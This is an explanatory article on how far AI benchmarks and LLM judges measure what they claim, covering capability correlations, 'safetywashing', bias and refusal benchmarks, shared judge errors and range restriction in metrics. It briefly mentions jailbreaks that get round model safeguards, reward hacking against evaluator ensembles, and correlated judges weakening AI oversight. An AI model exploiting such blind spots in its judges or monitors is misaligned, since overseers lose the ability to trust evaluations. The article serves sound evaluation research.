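In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between 27 tasks across 29 models. Their factor analysis produced three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Scores on all three rose with the logarithm of model size (correlations of 0.70, 0.51 and 0.49, respectively). But models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which a single general ability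 would not explain.

The factor model fitted poorly, as expected with so few language models. The reasoning factor also depended heavily on two versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on that factor. The next best model scored 1.04.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmark scores also correlate with general capability. They gave each model a capability score, a weighted sum of its capability benchmark results, with the weights chosen to make the score vary as much as possible between models. This score captured about 71% of the variance in those results across 26 chat models. They then correlated it with safety scores, with higher always meaning safer.

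| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

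Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three safety benchmarks look much like capability benchmarks. A developer could raise those safety scores just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also point out that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

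Two metrics for the same property can differ in how strongly they correlate with general capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues compared two calibration metrics on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

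The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, improves with accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model is 60% sure of every yes-or-no answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, since the model's accuracy then changes little.

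### Separating scale from capability

The invented example removes the effect of size by comparing models of the same size. Kearns (2025) does something similar with real data in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The thesis covers 4,395 openly available models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks such as tracking swapped objects and spotting sarcasm.

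The average Spearman correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's score from its number of parameters (the adjustable values in its network), using an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing. After he subtracted these predictions from the actual scores, the average correlation between the remainders was 0.48. Model size therefore explained part of the agreement, but much less than in the invented example.

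The remaining 0.48 may not reflect specific abilities. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in the amount and quality of their training data, and either difference could raise all 19 scores together. The number of parameters is also only a moderate guide to performance, since it explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask.

Kearns next built size into a factor model with five capabilities:

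capability = w × log(size) + remainder

score = λ₁ × capability 1 + … + λ₅ × capability 5 + error

An ordinary factor model has only the second equation. Adding the first lets size affect the scores through the capabilities. Kearns also transformed the scores so that they could follow an S-shaped curve.

The model with size fits better on one measure but slightly worse on another. With the transformed scores, adding size improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). But the comparative fit index, for which 1 is best, fell from 0.984 to 0.978.

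Kearns also argues that including size removes a misleading general factor. The largest factor explained 72% of the shared variance in the simplest model, which had neither size nor the transformation, and 41% in the full model. But it also explained 41% in the model with the transformation and without size, so most of the drop seems to come from the transformation rather than from including size.

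Finally, Kearns tested prediction by leaving out one subtask at a time and using the capabilities estimated from the other 18 to predict the top fifth of scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, and the capability-based predictions were more accurate on all 19 subtasks. This is good evidence that the subtasks share information that the number of parameters doesn't capture.

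The advantage of Kearns's model over an existing method that uses principal components, which had an error of 1.47, is much less certain. Kearns's model did better on 12 of 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average gain came from a single subtask.

If larger models reason better, part of the agreement between two reasoning benchmarks comes from reasoning itself, and controlling for model size removes that part too. Two benchmarks that stop agreeing after this adjustment may therefore still have something in common. Agreement that remains among models of similar size is stronger evidence than a raw correlation that the benchmarks measure the same thing.

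*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* does not adjust for general ability but suggests doing so in future work. Reasoning and knowledge may be distinguishable after that adjustment.

### Does format matter more than the construct?

Size is one rival explanation for agreement between benchmarks. Another is that the benchmarks have a similar design, which would be a method effect.

The first test used bias scores for gender and race. If the benchmarks measured gender bias, gender scores from two different benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, scores for different groups from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same group from different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. Some of the correlation within a benchmark may be real, since a model biased in one way may well be biased in another, but this doesn't explain why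 different measures of gender bias agree so poorly.

A second test used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. For each pair, the researchers predicted the correlation from whether the two benchmarks had the same label and whether they had the same scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free text matched to a stored answer, and free text scored by an LLM judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared label, so a shared format predicted correlation about twice as strongly. Because each benchmark appears in many pairs, ordinary significance tests don't apply, so the researchers used a partial Mantel test, which shuffles the benchmarks many times to see how large a coefficient chance would produce. Both coefficients were statistically significant under this test.

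When they reduced format to whether an LLM judge scored the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for the label fell to −0.058. This is weaker evidence for a method effect than it looks, because in this comparison LLM judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and no others. The large coefficient may therefore partly reflect the difference between refusal and capability.

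The exception was a multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other refusal benchmarks. For example, it correlated at 0.50 with questions from a law school admission test. But allowing for a second ability raised the AUC for that pair by 0.030, more than twice the average for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label. So although the two tests ranked models similarly, a single ability did not explain the individual answers as well as it did for those capability benchmarks.

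Judge-scored benchmarks may also share the judge's errors. Replacing the judge on four benchmarks left the gap between the two coefficients at 0.58, so the result does not depend on that particular judge.

### A bias benchmark that resembles a reasoning benchmark

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

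The researchers tested whether BBQ's accuracy score, currently labelled as a measure of bias, belongs with reasoning instead. Their relabelling statistic is the score's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks minus its average absolute correlation with the other bias benchmarks. They used absolute values because a strong negative correlation also shows a relationship. The statistic was 0.15 in favour of reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. They calculated the interval by resampling whole families of models, since models in one family tend to have similar scores.

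OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, fits much better under its current label than under reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, for which its statistics ranged from −0.62 to −0.52. The test therefore doesn't favour capability labels for every benchmark.

Earlier work had suggested the same about BBQ. In Burnell and colleagues' factor analysis, BBQ had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, though that factor depended heavily on two models. Ren and colleagues analyzed BBQ's two halves separately. Scores correlated with capability at 0.77 in the disambiguated half, where the text contains the answer, and at −0.37 in the ambiguous half, which includes the gym question.

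The accuracy score in the relabelling test averages both halves, so its resemblance to reasoning may come mainly from the disambiguated questions, which are closer to reading comprehension, and less from ambiguous questions like the one about the gym. Reporting the two halves separately would show whether newer models behave differently on the ambiguous half.

The relabelling result is also better evidence that BBQ accuracy doesn't represent a common bias construct than that it measures reasoning in particular. Bias benchmarks correlate weakly with one another, so even a score that tracks general ability only moderately could correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks.

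Developers rely on this benchmark. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, it was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A new model could score higher because it reads or reasons better, even if its bias is unchanged.

### What weak agreement among safety benchmarks means

The researchers say that safety may have many sides, and that what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user, the setting and the moral standard. They do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. The different sides of safety, like the parts of an Apgar score, need not correlate.

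Two bias benchmarks can disagree even if both work perfectly. DecodingTrust's fairness test gives a model details about a person, including race and gender, and asks it to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. It penalises a model whose predictions differ between groups. A benchmark on "difference awareness" rewards a model for treating groups differently where the context justifies it. A model that always ignored race and gender would tend to do well on the first and badly on the second.

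This reply is plausible for bias, and it is consistent with Bean and colleagues' finding that 61% of the benchmark papers they reviewed described their construct as a composite. But if bias has several unrelated sides, each benchmark may be a valid measure of one side and still be too narrow for the label "bias". No single benchmark could then support the claim that one model is less biased than another overall.

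The reply is less convincing for refusal benchmarks, which all test whether a model declines harmful requests. But some use plain requests and others use jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and a model may handle one much better than the other. Random error could also lower the correlations.

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a construct separately. This would also test whether benchmarks disagree because they measure different parts. If that is the reason, two reliable benchmarks for the same part, such as resistance to jailbreaks, should agree even if refusal benchmarks in general do not.

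## When do metrics agree because they share the same errors?

Metrics that share a flaw can agree for that reason alone, just as benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike. Agreement is strong evidence only when the metrics tend to make errors in different cases. Language models used as judges often make errors in the same cases, even when different companies built them.

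### The independence condition

Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that translation system E is better than system D. A metric that identifies the better of two systems 80% of the time scores E higher. This result is four times as likely if E is better (80%) as if it is worse (20%), so the odds that E is better rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second metric with the same accuracy also scores E higher. If its errors are independent of the first metric's, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If it always gives the same result as the first metric, the probability stays at 80%.

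The metrics need to be independent conditional on the truth, meaning that if E is actually worse, a mistake by the first metric doesn't make a mistake by the second more likely.

Most pairs of metrics fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two assessors are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

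Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, with each mistake coded as 1 and each correct verdict as 0. For the two metrics above, it gives:

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Probability that E is better if both favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 87% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

As the error correlation rises, the metrics agree more often, but their agreement is worth less.

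Two good metrics for the same construct should have correlated scores. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent. Two metrics with independent errors that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them, while two that are each right on 60% agree on only 52%. Agreement on 82% of questions would therefore be a strong sign of shared errors in the second pair but not in the first.

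To tell these cases apart, the team needs some gold judgements to measure how accurate the metrics are. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that judges' scores and disagreements cannot reveal an error that all the judges share without an outside reference or further assumptions. When 12 models judged the same responses in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), their scores correlated at 0.609 on average. The paper treats this as evidence of reliability, not validity, since the judges may have the same preferences.

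### How many independent metrics is a panel worth?

If n errors have equal variance and every pair correlates at ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single error. For m independent errors it would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of metrics:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Metrics | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
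| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.5 |

Three metrics whose errors correlate at 0.2 provide as much evidence as nine whose errors correlate at 0.4. At a correlation of 0.4, no number of metrics provides more evidence than 2.5 independent ones would.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority vote of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

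The majority vote was right on 72% of the pairs. In a simulation that kept each judge's typical mistakes but made those mistakes independent, it was right on about 94%. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes were independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority vote was wrong on 36.9% of the other pairs.

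Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity does not explain most of the problem. The effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the error correlation slightly, to 0.456.

Adding many more judges hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were equivalent to 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes on three similar tasks. That figure counts each verdict as right or wrong. When they instead asked how many randomly chosen people would match the panel at estimating the full spread of human answers, they got 2.3 to 3.8. Effective numbers calculated for different purposes are therefore not comparable.

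### Where shared errors come from

**Training data and base models.** Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer far more often than random guessing would predict:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from guessing |
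|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

In the Hugging Face data, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, after allowing for these similarities. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers.

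These results don't prove that the models learned the same mistakes from the same data, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. A faulty answer key would also produce shared errors, because two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. This could partly explain why better models appear to share more errors.

Shared errors also distort a judge's scores, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). For every judge, models whose mistakes were more similar to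 the judge's own got higher scores, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this favouritism within families by comparing how different judges treated the same candidates. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's models, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Two judges from the same family could therefore agree that a model from that family is better partly because they share this preference.

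Two overlap metrics that use the same reference translation will both penalise a good translation that is worded differently. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of error in question answering, where exact matching penalised models that wrote dates in British or Canadian style because the reference answers used American style. A second metric that matched text against those references would tend to repeat the error.

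Judges can also make the same errors because they share incomplete instructions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several judges the same criteria for scoring learners' essays. The human raters put 36.3% of their scores at the top two levels, but none of the main group of judges put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but they formed this explanation after seeing the errors and have not tested it.

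Metrics trained on the same people's ratings can learn the same habits. In HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies, human scores for correctness correlated at 0.94 with scores for overall helpfulness. A metric trained on these scores may separate the two no better than the raters did, as Xiao and colleagues warned about summary metrics. It would then agree with the raters, and with other metrics trained on their ratings, for a reason that has little to do with correctness. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one judge, Perplexity's Decider, whose training data included HelpSteer2 ratings. It matched 63.1% of the human scores in HelpSteer2, compared with 54.6% for the best of three general language models. Training on HelpSteer2 ratings may account for some of that lead.

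*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studied measures of how uncertain a model is about its answer. Researchers usually test such a measure by checking whether it gives higher uncertainty to answers that an automatic metric marks as wrong. A common uncertainty measure is based on the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every added word, so long answers look uncertain. ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, tends to give long answers low scores in its usual form, so they also look wrong. The two then agree partly because both react to length.

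Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty measures under seven correctness metrics, using four models and four datasets. Counting the words or characters in an answer looked like a competitive uncertainty measure under the overlap metrics but came last under LLM judges. The LLM judges also agreed most closely with human verdicts on 450 answers, each checked by four people. Random errors in the correctness metric would have made the comparison noisier without favouring any measure, but errors related to length favoured the measures that depend on length.

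LLM judges have stylistic preferences. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with hidden factors to LLM judges' scores for scientific peer reviews. One factor that they classed as separate from quality correlated at 0.49 with review length. Their method tries to remove such factors when combining the judges' scores. On one dataset, it reduced the average error by 26.8% compared with a majority vote, but by only about 9% compared with a simple average.

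The method needs a way to identify which factor is quality. By default, one version assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, which would be wrong if length affected all their scores more. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when that assumption is doubtful.

### Do judges with different designs make different errors?

Rao and Callison-Burch compared three recent LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For the learners' essays, average agreement on a version of kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between the judges and the labels.

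Noisy human labels could produce that gap even if the judges shared no errors, so repeated mistakes are stronger evidence of shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the 84 cases where Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, which has a similar design to Jev's, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

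Problems with the labels may explain part of this. In datasets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. But a different design clearly did not make the judges' errors independent.

### When does a mixed panel help?

In an influential 2024 paper arguing for panels, Verga and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small judges from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On three question-answering datasets, the panel's agreement with human verdicts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, against 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The panel cost less than a seventh as much.

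Most of that advantage came from choosing better judges, since the best single panel member scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87. GPT-4 also improved from 0.63 to 0.73 on the first dataset when the prompt included an instruction not to overthink.

Panels show less advantage in later tests that compare them with the best single judge. In Kohli's main test, the panel beat the best judge by only 0.2 points, and on two other datasets it lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, a team needs gold judgements to find the best judge. Without them, a panel protects the team from relying on a poor judge, even if it adds little to a good one.

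Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, used a small labelled sample to find out which judges were worth adding. They distinguish copies, which add nothing to the judges already chosen, from complements, which help in general, and specialists, which help on one type of item. Here are some of their accuracies on held-out data:

| Task | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges |
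|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical reasoning | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Comparing answers, including deceptive ones (LLMBar) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% |
| Checking harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Predicting users' preferences (Arena100K) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% |

For users' preferences, the procedure stopped after one judge. On LLMBar, the selected judges had information about which type of comparison each item came from, which a team may not have in practice. How the verdicts are combined also matters. A more elaborate method that used all seven LLMBar judges had a slightly lower squared error than the selected judges (0.180 versus 0.188), at about twice the cost.

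Choosing judges from different families is a reasonable start. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual judge. In Kohli's panel, though, the difference between families was small, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies.

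A lower error correlation also helps little if the new judge is less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts on true and false claims from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This happens because the product of the two error rates in the formula remains even when the correlation is zero.

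Replacing an accurate judge with a less accurate one sometimes improves a panel. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The judges they removed had largely duplicated others on the panel. These judges ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy and their replacements between 15th and 32nd, yet the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

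When all the judges are wrong, choosing among their answers cannot help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that estimates based on pairwise correlations understated how often this happens by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended questions. A team should therefore calculate the average correlation and also count the cases where every judge is wrong.

### Estimating error correlation from a small sample

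Suppose experts label 200 translations as acceptable or unacceptable, and three metrics do the same. Metrics A and B each make 40 errors, and metric C makes 50. In this invented example, the team counts how often each pair is wrong together:

| Pair | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Error correlation | Wrong when the pair agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 8 | 0.38 | 12.5% |
| A and C | 14 | 10 | 0.12 | 10.1% |
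| B and C | 14 | 10 | 0.12 | 10.1% |

Metrics A and B each have an error rate of 0.20, and their joint error rate is 0.10. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the correlation between their errors as (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.375. The average correlation over the three pairs is 0.20, so the three metrics are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.20), or about 2.1, independent metrics.

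C is the least accurate metric, but its agreement with A is more trustworthy than B's agreement with A. However, A and C differ on 62 translations, compared with only 40 for A and B, so pairing A with C leaves more cases for someone to settle.

Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized with about 200 items, but it averaged over 36 pairs of judges, and an estimate for a single pair is less certain. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.53 for A and B and from about −0.03 to 0.26 for A and C, so the team would need more labels to be confident that C is the better partner for A.

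For numerical scores, the team can put both metrics and the gold judgement on the same scale, subtract the gold score from each metric's score, and correlate the two sets of differences. Noise in the gold judgement inflates this correlation because it enters both sets. If two metrics have independent errors with a variance of 1 and the gold scores have random errors with a variance of 0.5, the differences will correlate at 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 even though the metrics share no errors. Averaging scores from more raters reduces this effect. The team can also repeat the calculation on items where the raters agree.

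Like a correlation between scores, the error correlation is unaffected by constant bias, so the team should also report each metric's average error. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three LLM judges agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than panels of medical experts. The study used 300 expert panel scores to calibrate the judges.

Some shared errors can be detected without gold judgements. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same claim with "smaller". If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. But the check misses the error when both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught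 between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, so its count is a minimum, not an estimate of the total.

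## Why does agreement weaken when only the best systems are compared?

Two metrics can agree well across all systems but poorly among the best ones, even if neither is less accurate there. The best systems differ little in quality, while the metrics' errors may be as large as they are for other systems.

### Same errors, smaller differences

In the simplest model, each metric's score is the true quality plus an error of its own:

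metric 1 = quality + error 1

metric 2 = quality + error 2

Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, that each metric's error has a standard deviation of 5, and that the errors are unrelated to quality and to each other. Each metric's scores then have a variance of 100 + 25 = 125, of which 100 comes from quality. The two metrics have only quality in common, so they correlate at 100 / 125 = 0.80.

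In a group of better systems whose quality has a standard deviation of 5, the variance of quality falls to 25 and the variance of the errors is still 25, so the correlation is 25 / 50 = 0.50. If the standard deviation falls to 2, the correlation is 4 / 29, or about 0.14. In this model, the correlation is the share of the scores' variance that comes from quality, so it falls when quality varies less, an effect psychologists call range restriction.

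A correlation of 0.80 therefore describes two metrics and a particular set of systems. The same two metrics would have a different correlation on another set.

### The range restriction formula

Nobody can select systems by their true quality, so a team selects them by a score. Universities and employers have long had the same problem. A university that wants to know how well an entrance test predicts grades has grades only for the students it admitted, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the standard formula for this case, which one can write as:

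r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation between the two metrics in the full set, and r′ is their correlation in the selected set. The ratio u is the selection metric's standard deviation in the selected set divided by its standard deviation in the full set.

The formula comes from splitting metric 2's variance into two parts. When both metrics are scaled to have a variance of 1, the part of metric 2 that follows a straight line in metric 1 has a variance of r², and the scatter around that line has a variance of 1 − r². Selecting systems on metric 1 shrinks the variance of the first part to r²u² but doesn't change the scatter. The new correlation is the standard deviation of the first part, ru, divided by metric 2's standard deviation among the selected systems.

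The derivation assumes that the relation is linear, that the scatter is equally large at every level, and that the team selected on metric 1 alone. If the scores are also normally distributed, the share of systems kept determines u:

| Systems kept | u | Correlation, if 0.9 in the full set | Correlation, if 0.7 in the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
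| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The third assumption matters more than it seems. In *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007), two simulated tests correlated at 0.50. Keeping only the top half on one test reduced the correlation to 0.33, as the formula predicts, and keeping the top half on a third, related test reduced it to 0.42. Keeping the top half on the sum of the two tests reduced it to 0.05. Under that rule, a candidate with a low score on one test needs a very high score on the other to be selected, which creates a negative relation that cancels most of the positive one.

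Sackett and colleagues found the same thing in real data. Among 1,787 students who had passed the entrance exams for medical and dental schools in Belgium, scores for science knowledge and cognitive ability correlated at only 0.13. Both scores had counted towards admission. Correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.46, whereas the usual correction for selection on a single test would have given 0.16. A leaderboard that ranks systems by the average of several metrics selects in much the same way, so those metrics could look almost unrelated among its top entries even if they agree fairly well overall.

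Selection can also raise a correlation. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* (Malevergne and Sornette, 2002) shows that for normally distributed scores, the correlation rises towards 1 when only extreme cases at both ends are kept. For example, keeping only the top 10% and bottom 10% on one metric raises a correlation from 0.70 to 0.87. A metric will therefore look better on a test set that mixes excellent and terrible translations than on a set of ordinary translations.

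### Two texts by Galen

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) provides data of this kind for ancient Greek. Three language models each translated ten passages from each of two works by Galen, a second-century physician, which gave 30 translations per work. Specialists agreed on the errors in each translation and scored it with a version of MQM that added a 25-point deduction for critical errors and counted all deductions per 100 words.

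*On Mixtures* sets out Galen's theory of bodily qualities, and the models translated it well. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a collection of recipes. Two of its ten passages were so full of rare names for minerals and plants that all three models failed on them.

| | *On Mixtures* | *Composition of Drugs* |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Standard deviation of expert scores | 4.8 | 26.2 |
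| Correlation with BERTScore | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with COMET | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with chrF++ | 0.00 | 0.55 |

BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the words of a translation with those of a reference translation, did best on the recipes. For *On Mixtures*, none of the seven metrics that Zainaldin and colleagues tested correlated significantly with the expert scores.

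Range restriction would account for much of this fall. The ratio u is 4.8 / 26.2, or 0.18, so by the formula BERTScore's correlation should drop from 0.85 to 0.28. The observed correlation was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.27 if the 30 translations are treated as independent. The predicted value is just outside that interval, but the 0.85 is also uncertain, and its own interval allows predictions from 0.18 to 0.41. The translations also aren't independent, since each passage has three of them, so the real uncertainty is larger. The observed correlation is therefore lower than expected but doesn't clearly contradict the formula.

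Comparing two different texts is a weak test because they differed in more than their range of quality. *On Mixtures* had two published translations to serve as references, and BERTScore used whichever matched better, while the recipes had only one reference, which the team wrote itself. About 85% of the variance in BERTScore on *On Mixtures* was between passages rather than between translations of the same passage. All three translations of the sixth passage scored about 93, and all three of the fourth scored about 90. When each translation is compared only with the other two of its passage, the correlation with the expert scores is about 0.19 instead of −0.10, though with so few translations this could be chance.

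The published scores allow a fairer test within one text. Without the two failed passages, the expert scores for the remaining 24 recipe translations have a standard deviation of 7.5. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.42, and the actual correlation is 0.41. The original 0.85 therefore depended heavily on six translations so bad that a reader who knew Greek could easily find them without a metric.

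### Why two metrics pick different winners

Range restriction affects the correlation between two metrics within a selected group, but a team may care more about whether the metrics would select the same group.

*Why the tails come apart* gives a geometric explanation. When two measures correlate imperfectly, a plot of one against the other forms an ellipse. The end of an ellipse is rounded, so the point furthest to the right isn't the highest point. In baseball, for example, the pitches that leave the hand fastest are not exactly the ones that cross the plate fastest, although the two speeds correlate strongly.

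For jointly normal scores with a correlation below 1, the share of top cases that two metrics have in common shrinks towards zero as "top" becomes stricter:

| Top cases | Shared, if the correlation is 0.9 | Shared, if the correlation is 0.7 | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69% | 47% | 10% |
| Top 1% | 54% | 27% | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 44% | 16% | 0.1% |

The overlap falls slowly and remains far above chance. With 20 systems, the top 10% is only two systems, so the limit matters little for an ordinary leaderboard. It matters more when a team generates thousands of outputs and keeps the best.

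Suppose a team generates several translations of a sentence and keeps the one that scores highest on metric 1. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the largest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 is 2.51 above it. In the model from the start of this section, the standard deviation is 10 for quality and 5 for each metric's error, so 80% of the winner's expected lead over the average translation on metric 1 comes from quality and 20% from error.

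| Translations | Winner's lead on metric 1 | Winner's lead in quality | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 5.6 |

Metric 2 has independent errors, so the winner's expected lead on metric 2 equals its expected lead in quality. With 100 translations, the team would see a lead of 28.0 on metric 1 and 22.4 on metric 2. Both metrics work exactly as before, though the team might conclude from the gap that metric 1 had become unreliable at high scores. Choosing from more translations is still worthwhile, since the winner's expected quality rises by 8.7 points.

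### When the scores are not normal

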